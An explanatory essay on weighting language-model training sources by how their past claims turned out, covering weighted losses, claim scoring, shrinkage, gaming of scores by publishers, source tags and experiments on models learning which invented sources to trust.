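# Weighting training sources by the later accuracy of their claims

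## What the proposal is and the ideas it rests on

A large language model is a program that produces text. Developers train it on trillions of words from newspapers, journals, forums, company sites and blogs. Some of these sources have been right far more often than others, but standard training methods don't account for the difference. The proposal is to give more weight in training to sources whose claims have more often proved accurate.

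In an invented example, two newspapers write about a bridge under construction in March 2021. The Courier reports that it will open before the end of 2022, and the Herald reports that it will not. The bridge opens in May 2024, so the Herald was right. A developer who later trains a model on both archives will normally include each article once, and the training procedure will give the Courier's claim as much weight as the Herald's. This is true even if the Courier has been wrong about bridges, elections and interest rates for twenty years.

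The proposal is to give sources more influence in training when their past claims have proved accurate. A source is any author, outlet, website or institution to which one can attribute a set of documents. Someone collects each source's dated claims and checks how they turned out. A claim is resolved when later events or evidence have settled it under a stated rule. The dated claims and their outcomes form the source's track record, which is used to compute a source weight: a number that sets how often the source's text comes up in training, or how much its loss counts. For example, if one newspaper's claims prove more accurate than another's, the first newspaper's weight goes up and the second's goes down. The change applies to everything they have published, including articles on matters that nobody can check yet. The benefit would have to come from those unchecked articles, since a developer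 who only wanted to fix a known error could correct the article that contains it. Nobody appears to have published a test of the whole process, from scored claims to weights to a trained model, so the evidence comes from tests of its parts and from neighbouring fields.

### Why training rewards imitation

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The developer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives the model the beginning of a document, and has it assign a probability to every possible next token. The penalty, called the loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.1 gives 2.3. An optimiser then adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss, and repeats this with the next batch of text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and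 colleagues (2025) write the objective as the average of −log p(x) over texts x from the training distribution, where p(x) is the model's probability for the text.

That formula has no term for truth. If half the articles with the same opening go on to say the bridge will be ready on time and half say it won't, a model gets the lowest average loss by giving each continuation a probability of 50%, whatever happened to the bridge. Kalai and colleagues list "garbage in, garbage out" among the causes of false output, because large collections of text contain many factual errors and a model that has only been pretrained may replicate them. They add that later training removes some of these errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

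True statements are consistent with one another, which may give them an advantage in training when errors are random, but the advantage seems to disappear when the errors are consistent too. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested something close to the bridge case, with mathematics in place of news. The training text contained 5,000 problems, each with one correct and one wrong solution. Krestnikov then measured the correct solution's share of the probability against every wrong solution that the error generator could have written. A model that only copies frequencies scores 50%. With random errors, the largest of the four main models (86 million parameters) gave the correct solution 59%, and the three smaller ones showed no preference for it. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution got between 43.5% and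 48.8%, depending on the model's size. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% to the false solutions being slightly shorter. In a further experiment, on models of up to 3 billion parameters, making the errors predictable moved the correct solution from 5 points above 50% to 7 points below it.

These models are small and the text is of a narrow kind, and the models did shift somewhat toward the truth and away from one false rule that was constructed differently. Still, I doubt that a newspaper's mistakes are random.

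A newspaper with a house view on inflation errs in the same direction year after year, and Krestnikov's models mostly failed to filter out consistent errors like these.

### The weighted loss

Ordinary pretraining minimises the plain sum of the documents' losses. Source weighting puts a factor in front of each one:

L = w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + … + wₙℓₙ

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on document i, and wᵢ is the weight of the source that published it. If every weight is 1, this is ordinary training.

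Suppose the Herald has a weight of 3 and the Courier a weight of 1, their two articles are all the model has on the bridge, and nothing in the surrounding text shows which paper is which. The weighted loss is −3 log p − log(1 − p), where p is the model's probability that the text continues with "will not open in time". This loss is lowest at p = 3/4, compared with 1/2 if the weights were equal. In this simplified case, the model's probability for each paper's claim equals that paper's share of the total weight. But if the model can tell the papers apart by their style, it can learn to predict each paper's claim in text written in that paper's style, whatever the weights. The rival proposal to attach source tags builds on that ability.

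A developer can get the same effect without changing the loss by showing the model the Herald's article more often. Suppose the current loss is 2 on the Herald's article and 4 on the Courier's. The weighted average is (3 × 2 + 1 × 4) / 4 = 2.5. Drawing one article at random, the Herald's with probability 3/4 and the Courier's with probability 1/4, gives an expected loss of 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 2.5. The same arithmetic holds for the gradients, the directions in which each article would shift the parameters, so at any given moment both methods shift them the same way on average. Over a whole run, their results can differ slightly because weighting takes a single large step where sampling takes several ordinary ones.

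Thakkar, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2023) used the first method in *Self-Influence Guided Data Reweighting for Language Model Pre-training*. They multiplied the gradients of small groups of examples by weights before adding them up, and their multilingual models scored better than models trained without this weighting. They based the weights on how strongly an example affects the model's prediction of that same example. This doesn't measure accuracy, but the same procedure could use weights calculated in other ways.

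When the more accurate source is small, resampling repeats its text many times and drops much of the larger source. Suppose the Herald's archive holds 2 billion tokens, the Courier's holds 8 billion, and the training budget is 10 billion. Equal weights allow one pass through each. A weight of 3 gives the Herald 4.3 billion tokens, just over two passes, and leaves out more than a quarter of the Courier's text. A weight of 30 gives the Herald 4.4 passes and includes only 15% of the Courier, leaving out recipes, court reports and football results that were presumably fine to train on.

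Each repeat is also less useful than the last. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented family of models, notes that returns diminish rapidly after a handful of repetitions and sets a ceiling of seven copies. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection AI, describes a cap of about two for English web text. Very large weights therefore do little for a small source. Multiplying the loss avoids the extra passes, but the model still learns from the same small set of sentences.

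### How developers choose data now

Developers already give some text more weight than other text, using criteria other than the later accuracy of its claims. A common method is a quality classifier, a small and fast program that scores every page. For Beam, the team had a strong language model judge whether each of several hundred thousand pages was worth keeping, trained a classifier on those judgements, and kept the best-scoring 45% of the English web tokens. Repeating the better kept pages more often made training roughly 10% more efficient than sampling all the kept pages evenly.

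The other main way to weight training data is by its predicted effect on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The *Olmo 3* team trained many tiny models on different mixtures of text, fitted a regression from mixture to performance on each task, and solved for the mixture with the best predicted average. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which describes a collection of openly licensed text, comes closest to a published list of source weights. Its compilers trained a model on each source separately, tested the results, and then used a rule of thumb to decide how many times to repeat each source: six passes for scientific preprints and a quarter of a pass for the Biodiversity Heritage Library. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) drops preset quality criteria and infers each example's weight from its influence on the model's behaviour.

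*Predictive Data Selection* (Shum, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced PreSelect, a method that shows how well selection by benchmark can work. It rests on the observation that, on some texts, the better the model, the lower its loss. The researchers ranked six of Meta's Llama models by their average score on 12 benchmarks and measured each model's loss on 900,000 web pages. A page's score is the fraction of the 15 pairs of models in which the one with the better benchmark average also has the lower loss on that page. The researchers then trained a classifier on about 200,000 of the highest-scoring pages and 200,000 of the lowest, and used it to pick the top 10% of a much larger pool.

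A one-billion-parameter model trained on 30 billion tokens chosen this way averaged 33.4 on a group of representative benchmarks. The same model averaged 28.1 when trained on 30 billion random tokens and 31.3 when trained on 300 billion random tokens.

A page's score does not depend on whether its claims came true. Wikipedia's share of the text rose from 0.4% in a random sample to 3.1% in the selection, but the next sites on the list carry fan fiction and erotica. That is acceptable in a method for finding text that raises benchmark scores. The words that count most heavily against a page include "Published:", "Updated:", "By:" and "2020", so a filter like this one tends to discard pages with dates and bylines. This is a problem for anyone who wants to score sources, because a track record depends on both.

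Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2025), in *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, apply a similar idea to whole web domains, and theirs is the closest existing method to source weighting. Using 90 public models, they rank domains by how strongly low loss on a domain correlates with high benchmark scores. They then select domains from the top of the list, using each once, until they fill the token budget. In their own tests, which add a page-level classifier at the end, the method outperformed a leading hand-engineered filter on a lightly processed pool and came close to it on a heavily filtered one. Shum and colleagues got a much worse result when they selected by domain, scoring 28.6, barely above random selection. They attribute this to the coarseness of domain-level selection, since high-ranking domains contain bad pages and rejected ones contain good pages. A track-record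 weight would have the same problem if it applied equally to everything published under one name.

### Scoring claims

Weighting sources by accuracy requires a way to measure it. For forecasts with a stated probability, a standard choice is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If a forecaster gives rain a 90% chance on Monday, 60% on Tuesday and 20% on Wednesday, and it rains only on Monday, the squared differences are 0.01, 0.36 and 0.04, and their mean is 0.137. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who says 50% every day always scores 0.25. A forecaster who said 100%, 100% and 0% would have favored the same outcome each day but scored 0.333, because the squared difference for Tuesday would be 1.

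Forecasts are calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, it rains on about 70% of the days to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. Checking this requires many forecasts at each probability level. A calibrated forecaster can still be uninformative. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. The Brier score does reflect how informative forecasts are. It is 0.21 for that forecaster and 0 for one who is certain and right every day.

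Newspapers seldom state probabilities, so whoever compiles the record must decide how to score a prediction that says only that something "will" happen. They must also decide which statements to score. The statements about the bridge are of three kinds.

The opening date is a forecast. Nobody could have looked it up in March 2021, and even a careful source will sometimes get forecasts wrong through bad luck. A claim that the contractor had already missed two safety inspections would be a factual report. It would already be true or false when printed, and documents or a later correction could settle it, so an error would more likely come from poor checking than from poor foresight. A claim that a new coating halves corrosion would be a scientific finding, which later studies may replicate or overturn. Replication can take years, and a study that fails to replicate the finding may itself be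 flawed.

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) makes a similar division in its plan for a browser tool that rates public figures on their past statements, with separate ratings for factual claims, predictions and promises. The tool is for readers and does not involve training data, but the reason for separate ratings also applies to weighting sources. A newspaper can be accurate about the missed inspections and very unreliable about opening dates, and a single weight would average the two.

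The two main alternatives to source weighting are to label each document with its source and let the model learn which sources to trust, or to train the model directly on truth or outcomes. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) took the second approach in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, using forecasting questions they generated from daily news. The choice among the three approaches depends on five questions: whether a source's record predicts its later accuracy well enough, whether anyone can keep hindsight out of the records and the tests, how to handle claims that take decades to resolve, whether sources that were right early but outnumbered would lose weight, and whether the resulting model would be better calibrated.

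## The case for weighting sources by their track record

The case for source weighting rests on the claims in the two newspapers' archives that are still unresolved, such as whether the new coating halves corrosion, whether the contractor is hiding its debts, and when the next bridge will open. A developer can't teach the model the answers, but does know who made each claim and how often that source has been right before.

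The case for weighting sources by their track record depends on large and lasting differences in accuracy between them. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions the Herald has been right 80% of the time and the Courier 55%, and the two disagree about an open question. If both answers are equally likely beforehand and the papers make their mistakes independently, the Herald's chance of being right is (0.8 × 0.45) / (0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.55), or about 77%. A model that gave both papers equal weight would put it at 50%. If the records were 66% and 64%, the same formula would give 52%, and weighting would add little.

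A bad source can also be easier to catch than a bad article. One article by a careless reporter may read exactly like one by a careful reporter, but over a few hundred articles the carelessness shows. Zahn, Beton and Chana (2026), in *ANML*, found something similar when ten simulated contributors supplied labelled images of handwritten digits for training a classifier. Four of the ten attached wrong labels. When the wrong labels were easy to spot, judging the images one at a time improved the result by 57.5%, and judging whole contributors improved it by 74.3%. When the wrong labels were plausible, the figures were 16.7% and 87.8%. Newspapers don't plant errors the way these contributors did, but many weak signs about one newspaper add up in the same way.

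A track record is also harder to fake than the signs of quality that developers use now. Quality classifiers score pages on how they read, and anyone with a language model can produce pages that read well. Counting links rewards popularity. To earn a good track record, a newspaper has to publish correct claims before the outcomes are known, which is difficult without being well informed.

Leaving the mix of sources alone isn't neutral, because reputable news sites are more likely than misinformation sites to shut out AI crawlers. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) compared how the two groups use robots.txt, the file in which a site's owner asks automated crawlers to stay away from some or all pages. Among sites with such a file, 60.0% of the reputable ones shut out at least one AI crawler completely, against 9.1% of the misinformation sites. A developer who honours those requests and then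 counts every remaining page once has tilted the mix towards the worse sources. Weighting can correct part of the tilt, but it can't restore the missing text.

Models also pick up preferences among sources that nobody chose. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) looked for the origin of these preferences by counting documents that contain both a source's name and the phrase "journalistic standards", but the counts didn't match the models' rankings of the sources. In *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a model that handles both images and text ranked eight news brands by trustworthiness in nearly the same order as Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news outlets (the rank correlation was 0.88, though with only eight brands it could plausibly be as low as 0.26). That model seems to have learned the brands' reputations, which may not match how accurate their claims turned out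 to be. Weights based on track record would at least be computed deliberately, and people could check them.

### From an archive to a weight

The first step is to decide who made each claim. If the Courier quotes a minister who promises that the bridge will open in 2022, the forecast is the minister's, and the Courier is responsible only for quoting it correctly. If forty papers print the same story from a news agency, the agency has made one claim, and counting it forty times would wrongly raise or lower the track records of all forty papers.

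At this scale, a language model would then have to find the claims. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* tested this on a single document, a 2021 essay that forecasts the course of AI year by year. The human evaluator listed 33 predictions. The model listed 29, of which the evaluator accepted 23, including two missing from the human list. That was the best result from several ways of instructing the model, and the essay consists mostly of forecasts, so a model would probably do worse on a newspaper archive. Random omissions only shorten a source's record. Missing quiet successes more often than bold failures would be more serious, because it would make the source look less accurate than it is.

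Each claim needs its date of first publication, since an editor may have changed the article after the event. It also needs a resolution rule. Suppose the claim is "The bridge will open before the end of 2022," and buses start to cross in December 2022 but cars only in March 2023. The rule has to define which of these counts as opening. It should be written by someone who doesn't know the outcome, because a judge who does can interpret a vague claim either way.

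Resolving the claims mostly means looking things up, but it is easy to do badly. World Monitor (2026), a site that publishes forecasts on subjects such as commodity prices and diplomacy, released a scorecard of its own accuracy in July 2026. It withdrew the figures in October after an audit found that the scoring process had recorded some outcomes without checking the data needed to determine them, counted some forecasts more than once, and scored some at a different probability from the one originally published. Any of these faults could raise or lower a newspaper's weight for years before anyone noticed.

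A source's score can depend heavily on how its predictions are graded. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions, and the next year's edition grades them. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, its graders counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% if a partial hit earns half a point. Nine percentage points is a large gap when the aim is to rank sources, and in this case the source graded its own predictions.

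Scores should be separate for each topic as well as for each kind of claim, but splitting them leaves fewer claims to base each score on. Two hundred resolved claims spread evenly over ten topics leave twenty per topic, and a source with twenty claims can look very good or very bad by luck.

The usual remedy for a short track record is shrinkage, which moves a source's measured accuracy towards the group average, and moves it further when the source has fewer claims. Suppose source A has been right on 9 of 10 resolved claims (90%) and source B on 140 of 200 (70%). If sources in general are right 60% of the time, we can give each one an imaginary starting record of 30 right out of 50. A's accuracy becomes (9 + 30) / (10 + 50) = 0.65, and B's becomes (140 + 30) / (200 + 50) = 0.68, which puts B ahead. A's figure moves more because A has only 10 real claims to combine with the 50 imaginary ones,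 while B has 200.

A source with accuracy p can be weighted by its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). This is the best choice for a vote on yes-or-no questions among sources that err independently.

| | Source A | Source B |
|---|---|---|
| Right, of resolved claims | 9 of 10 | 140 of 200 |
| Raw accuracy | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Log-odds of raw accuracy | 2.20 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy after shrinkage | 0.65 | 0.68 |
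| Log-odds weight after shrinkage | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Without shrinkage, A's text would count 2.6 times as much as B's, but with it, B's text counts about 1.2 times as much as A's. At the same 60% average, A stays ahead only if the starting record is worth fewer than about 24 claims. The developer should base the size of the starting record on how much the well-documented sources really differ in accuracy. If they are all close to 60%, a score of 9 out of 10 is probably luck, and the starting record should be large.

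Log-odds weights also suit voting better than training. If the model can't tell apart the two papers with accuracies of 80% and 55%, its probability for each paper's claim would be that paper's share of the weight. Their log-odds are 1.39 and 0.20, so the more accurate paper would get 87% of the weight, but its chance of being right when the two disagree is only 77%. Weights proportional to the plain odds, 4 and 1.22, would give the correct 77%. Plain odds fail when there are many sources on each side, because independent evidence multiplies the odds while training weights only add up. A source that is wrong more than half the time has negative log-odds, and a negative weight would train the model away from the source's grammar and vocabulary as well as its claims, so the developer would have to use zero instead. In practice, the developer can use the formula to rank sources and roughly scale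 their weights, but would have to find the right strength by experiment.

### Systems that already score sources

A team at Google built much of this pipeline for the whole web, with one large difference in what it scored. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to rate websites by the correctness of their facts, where search engines had relied on links. The team used 16 extraction programs to pull 2.8 billion simple statements from more than two billion pages. Each statement has a subject, a property and a value, such as Barack Obama, nationality, USA. The method scored the 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites from which the software, by its own estimate, had correctly extracted at least five statements.

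Nobody had a list of which statements were true, so the method estimates truth and accuracy together. It can start by assuming that every source is right 80% of the time. It then estimates the most likely value of each fact from a weighted vote, resets each source's accuracy to the average probability of the statements it makes, and repeats. A source with accuracy A gets a vote of ln(nA / (1 − A)), which is the log-odds weight adjusted for n, the number of possible wrong values. In the paper's example, four pages give Obama's nationality as American and two as Kenyan. If each page has an accuracy of 0.6 and there are ten wrong values, each vote is ln 15, or 2.7. The totals are 10.8 and 5.4, which give the correct answer, American, a probability of 99.5%.

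The "multi-layer" part of the model handles the extraction software's mistakes. In the same example, five extraction programs read eight pages and between them report "USA" twelve times and "Kenya" twelve times, though only two of the pages name Kenya. A simple count would give a tie and attribute the errors to the pages. The model estimates how reliable each program is and gives less weight to readings that only the unreliable programs produce. Dong and colleagues had found earlier that extraction errors are far more common than errors by the sources. A pipeline that uses language models to find claims needs the same precaution. In the test on the 2021 essay, the evaluator rejected six of the 29 predictions the language model had found, and a careless grader would have attributed those six to the essay's author.

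Short records were a problem here too, since 74% of web pages supplied fewer than five statements. The team pooled these pages with others from the same site, a method similar to shrinkage but cruder.

The team compared the estimated probabilities with Freebase, a large public database of facts, and found them fairly well calibrated. They also sampled 100 websites with scores above 0.9, checked ten statements from each by hand, and judged 85 of the sites trustworthy. Most of the other 15 failed because their statements were trivial. One site about Hindi films, for example, mostly stated that the films were in Hindi. Only 20 of the 85 trustworthy sites scored above 0.5 on PageRank, Google's link-based measure of a page's standing. Across 2,000 random sites, PageRank and the accuracy score were almost unrelated. Of 15 well-known gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were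 in the bottom half for accuracy. This is good evidence that prestige is a poor guide to accuracy, at least for simple facts.

But the scores measure agreement with other extracted statements, and in some versions with Freebase, at one moment in 2014, rather than how claims turned out. In March 2021 no page could confirm when the bridge would open, and a method of this kind would have picked whichever date more of the trusted sites printed. A source that is right before the others is scored as wrong until they agree with it. Sites that copy one another also count as separate sources, which the team described as an unsolved problem at the scale of the web.

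Forethought has proposed a browser tool that would rate public figures partly by how their claims turned out. The tool would compile a person's public statements, sample and date claims from them, and sort the claims by kind. A language model would then compare factual claims with primary sources and predictions with later events, and the tool would combine the results into ratings that readers could inspect and question. Forethought estimates that each claim would take thousands of tokens, that each person would have between hundreds and tens of thousands of claims, and that each person's record would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars in total. At $100 each, records for ten thousand sources would cost $1 million, which a company that trains large models could afford.

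A developer using the plan to weight training sources would avoid some of its difficulties. Forethought worries about getting people to care and to trust the ratings, but a developer can apply weights without persuading any readers. Contested subjects would be harder to handle. Forethought suggests letting each user name the sources they trust, or marking the claim as controversial. A model trained once for everybody can't use different trusted sources for each user, so the developer would have to leave contested claims out of the track record or choose the trusted sources for all its users.

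In 2025 a software developer built a small system of this type for the *All-In* podcast, whose hosts talk about technology, markets and politics. It transcribes the episodes, identifies the speakers, extracts each prediction, and has a language model with web search grade it as right, wrong, ambiguous or too early to call. Most of the hosts did little better than a coin flip. One host's accuracy rose from 40% in 2020 to 68% in 2025, and different hosts were strong on different topics. These results give some support for scoring by topic and giving older results less weight. Two models from different companies gave the same grade on 89% of the predictions that they marked right or wrong.

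The comparison with a coin flip doesn't mean much, though, because the predicted events didn't all have even odds. A host who forecasts long shots and is right half the time is doing very well. Agreement between two models is also weak evidence that the grades are correct, because models can share the same mistakes. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) cites an audit by Yang and Menczer in which nine language models rated the credibility of websites. The models' ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with one another but only about 0.50 with those of human experts.

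Credibility ratings exist for some websites, but there are hardly any records of how accurate sites' claims turned out to be. *CrediBench* (Kondrup, Sabry and colleagues, 2026) contains monthly maps of 45 to 51 million web domains, with their text and the links between them. Experts have scored the credibility of 11,520 of these domains, or about one in 4,000. The team trained models to predict scores for the rest, with an average error of 0.107 on a scale from 0 to 1, down from 0.162 for earlier methods. They also collected good-or-bad labels for 662,575 domains, but most come from lists of phishing sites (fake pages that steal passwords) and fewer than 5,000 come from lists about misinformation. These labels would help a developer filter out fraud, but not choose between two newspapers.

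Eldifrawi and colleagues worked on a smaller scale but came closer to measuring a track record. They had a language model check 25,141 articles from 300 domains against web searches and label each one factual, mixed or misleading. A simple classifier predicted a domain's factuality rating correctly 90% of the time when all articles counted equally, and 95% of the time when recent articles counted more. An article from a domain's latest year got full weight, one from a year earlier got half, and one from four years earlier got a fifth. Favoring recent articles makes sense for a newspaper that has changed owners, but a track record can't favor recent claims too heavily, because the claims that have had time to resolve are mostly old.

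Both projects predict the opinions of professional raters. The predictions can extend those opinions to more domains, but they can't show whether the raters were right.

### Would sources game the scores?

Once a score affects something a source wants, the source has a reason to raise the score. The easiest way is to make safe claims. Suppose source B, which got 140 of 200 claims right, also publishes 300 forecasts such as "the bridge will still be standing next month", and all of them come true. Its record is now 440 out of 500. After the same shrinkage, its accuracy is 0.85 and its weight rises from 0.75 to 1.77, although its journalism has not improved.

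Forethought's answer is to keep a separate count of who makes interesting claims. That may suit readers, who can weigh the two numbers themselves, but a developer has to combine them into one weight, and a bonus for interesting claims could reward sensational ones. A better answer is to score each claim against what an informed outsider would have said at the time. If the outsider gives the bridge a 99% chance of standing next month, a source that is certain of it and right improves on the outsider's Brier score by 0.0001. If the outsider is at 50% on a question, a source that is certain and right improves on the score by 0.25. Safe claims therefore add almost nothing to a source's record. However, somebody must produce an outsider's forecast for every claim without using anything that came out later.

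Hedging is fairly easy to deal with. Forethought suggests scoring a vague claim by averaging over its plausible readings. If the Courier writes that the bridge "could well" open in 2022, a grader might read that as either a 40% or a 60% chance. One reading gets a Brier score of 0.16 and the other 0.36, so the average is 0.26 whether or not the bridge opens that year. Someone who knew nothing could do about as well by always saying 50%, so a good source's score will get worse if it starts to hedge. Hedging helps a source only if the grader drops vague claims from the record, as a grader with an "ambiguous" category is tempted to do, because the source's failures can then go uncounted while its clear successes still count.

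Sites shouldn't be able to hide failed predictions by deleting them if the developer keeps old crawls. CrediBench uses monthly snapshots from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so an article that was online in March and gone in June still counts. Forethought would also track who deletes content. Old crawls don't help with sites that have always blocked crawlers, because no old copies exist. Many good newspapers block crawlers for commercial reasons, so a developer can't treat a missing archive as evidence that a site is hiding failed predictions.

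Two other tricks are harder to stop. A source with a bad record can start again under a new name, and shrinkage will place it at the average. Zahn and colleagues would start newcomers lower, at 0.30 to 0.50 on their scale, but a contributor with a history of poor work gets 0.10 to 0.30, so a bad source can still gain by renaming itself, and honest newcomers start with lower scores too. A patient source could also be accurate on many small matters and lie about the one on which it makes money. Scoring by topic limits the damage only if the lie falls in a topic where the source hasn't already earned trust.

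Faked credentials can make a model less accurate than if it had ignored credentials. Zahn and colleagues simulated this by letting 40% of their attackers obtain better credentials than typical honest contributors. On two small datasets, a model that used the credentials made on average 13.6% more errors than one that ignored them, though the results varied widely between runs. A more cautious version avoided the extra errors by ignoring credentials whenever they didn't fit the patterns in the data. But it also loses some useful information, because good credentials don't always fit those patterns either.

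Gaming doesn't affect text that already exists. Whoever wrote the Courier's articles in 2021 wasn't trying to influence a training weight, and can't go back and do it now. The first model trained this way would use mostly honest records, and gaming would grow only as new text came in and sources learned what raises their weights. A developer could slow that down by keeping the weights secret, but Forethought wants its ratings to be public because they are supposed to make public figures more careful. Secrecy would also make errors in the weights, like those in World Monitor's scorecard, much harder for outsiders to find. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the method and let auditors see the individual weights.

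### Source scores in training so far

No published project appears to have used resolved claims to weight a language model's training sources, but a few have used other kinds of source scores for a similar purpose, or offered to.

In February 2023 NewsGuard (2023), a company whose journalists rate the reliability of news sites, began offering its 100-point ratings to AI developers as a signal for training. According to the conservative Free Beacon, the company recommended them for supervised learning, the stage at which developers train a model on examples of good answers. The Free Beacon, which was hostile to the idea, pointed out that NewsGuard's co-founder had suggested in 2020 that the *New York Post*'s story about Hunter Biden's laptop was a hoax. If developers instead weighted sources by how their claims turned out, critics could name the claim they think was graded wrongly rather than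 argue about the raters.

A hobby project does the opposite and trains a model to distrust prestige. Its *Complete Training Guide* explains how to fine-tune a model with the technology writer Brian Roemmele's "empirical distrust" loss term. Each document gets an authority score, and the model is supposed to trust low-scoring documents more. Patents from before 1970 get 0.05, medical guidelines 0.85 and Wikipedia 0.90. The scores come from a document's type, age, citations and wording, and nobody checks whether the patents' claims held up. The project does show that it is technically easy to attach a number to every source and use it in the loss, so the difficulty is in choosing the number.

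The nearest thing to a real test comes from Zahn and colleagues, whose formula includes a reputation score for each contributor's past quality. They made up the reputations, and they trained small classifiers on tables and images, with no running text. On a dataset of 178 wines in which 30% of the training labels were wrong, a classifier trained on everything equally had an error rate of 26.0%. Dropping examples that looked inconsistent with the rest cut this to 12.4%. Multiplying in the reputation score and a score for whether anyone had verified the data cut it to 4.6%. On their largest dataset, of 32,561 census records, a similar method reduced errors by only 2% compared with the consistency check alone.

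They also varied how closely the two outside scores tracked the real quality of the data. With a correlation of 0.7, the error rate on the wines was 7.0%. At 0.5 it was 11.3%, hardly better than with the consistency check alone, and at 0.3 it was 15.3%, clearly worse. Adding the scores to the consistency check instead of multiplying them was safer, and still helped a little at 0.3. No one knows exactly how high the correlation must be for language models, but a weak score can do harm if a developer gives it too much weight. Zahn and colleagues assume that scientific credentials correlate with quality at 0.6 to 0.8. For newspapers, someone would have to measure the correlation by checking whether those that were right in the past were also right later.

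## The case for labelling sources and letting the model learn whom to trust

Weighting sources by their track record requires a scorer, and the scorer's mistakes end up in the model. A developer can avoid the scoring by labelling each document with its source, using what is called a source tag, and letting the model learn during training which sources to trust. For example, each article from the Courier would begin with the Courier's web address.

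The argument for source tags is that learning from a usually accurate source helps a model predict other text. Suppose that hundreds of articles from 2024 onwards mention when the bridge opened. A model that had learned the claim in the Herald's 2021 article would predict them better than one that had learned the Courier's. If the same happens with thousands of other stories, the model can lower its loss by absorbing what follows the Herald's tag and discounting what follows the Courier's. The hope is that it will do the same with articles that no later text confirms or contradicts, such as the one about the coating that halves corrosion.

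Tags have practical advantages over weights. They are easy to add, because web crawls already record the address of every page. They also let the developer keep all the text, whereas heavy resampling drops some of it. Nobody has to divide a source's short record into topics, because training can draw on every sentence that some other document bears on. In principle, the model could learn that the Courier is right about football and wrong about interest rates.

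However, a model can use a tag to imitate a newspaper without believing it. It can learn to predict hopeful opening dates after the Courier's tag and cautious ones after the Herald's without learning which paper is right. Training rewards this imitation directly, because it lowers the loss on the newspapers' own articles. It rewards believing the better paper less directly, because that lowers the loss only on other documents. But a user who asks when the next bridge will open needs the model to believe the better paper. The best evidence that models learn to do so comes from small experiments with invented sources.

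### Experiments with invented sources

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, tested whether a model can work out from its training text which of two news outlets to believe. They invented 60 chatbots and two outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which gave conflicting descriptions of what each chatbot does. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included descriptions that named no outlet, each of which matched one of the two outlets. An outlet's reliability was the share of these descriptions that matched it. The team set the reliability of TechNews at 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%, and BusinessNews got the remainder. They then fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on all this text and asked it what the other 20 chatbots do.

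| Reliability of TechNews | Answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 100% | 98% |

For those 20 chatbots, the model had seen only two conflicting descriptions, so it had to choose between them by the outlets' records on the other 40, and it chose well. Someone who has to give a single answer should always side with the better source, even if that source is right only 75% of the time. The test therefore doesn't show whether the model gave TechNews's description the 75% probability it should have had in that case. The test also required the model only to recall a description. When Berglund and colleagues tried to get a model to behave like the chatbot that the more reliable outlet had described, the early results were inconclusive.

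In that experiment, the model learned the outlets' records and the disputed claims at the same time. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) separated the two to test whether a source's past reliability changes how much a model learns from its new statements.

They started with 4,000 famous people and six facts about each, such as occupation, nationality and date of birth. They replaced each name with a random string, or alias, so that Cleopatra might become "xyz". One type of training document contains a question about an alias and its answer, such as a question about what xyz did, followed by "Queen". Another type, a definition, consists of a tag, an alias and a name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The tag, a random string of six characters, represents the source. Because it is random, the model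 has no information about it beforehand.

In the first stage of training, the team fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on questions and definitions about 70% of the people. Half of the definitions carried one tag and were always right, meaning that the answers about the alias were true of the person named. The other half carried a different tag and were always wrong, so if one said that "abc" was Socrates, the answers about abc didn't fit Socrates.

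The second stage used new people and new aliases, and its training text contained only definitions, with no questions. The model therefore gained nothing in this stage by treating the tags differently, and its training loss was practically the same on all the definitions. When the team then asked it questions about the new aliases, it answered more of them correctly if the definition had carried the reliable tag than the unreliable one. The difference was small, but it held up over 20 repetitions with fresh tags, aliases and groups of people. It was larger when the team asked only for the name behind an alias. The team calls the effect implicit meta-learning, because the model learned something about how to learn although nobody designed the training to teach it that.

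The effect grew as the tags became more reliable. When each tag was right half the time, the model ignored the tags, as it should. When the good tag was right 95% of the time and the bad tag only 5%, the model absorbed the good tag's false definitions more than the bad tag's true ones. This is worrying because questions and answers about the same aliases, also in the training text, contradicted the false definitions and supported the true ones. A model could likewise absorb the rare mistakes of a newspaper with an excellent record, even when other articles correct them. *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar result for multiple-choice questions in which an annotation marks one of the options. The more often the annotation was right in training, the more often the fine-tuned models followed it when it was misleading.

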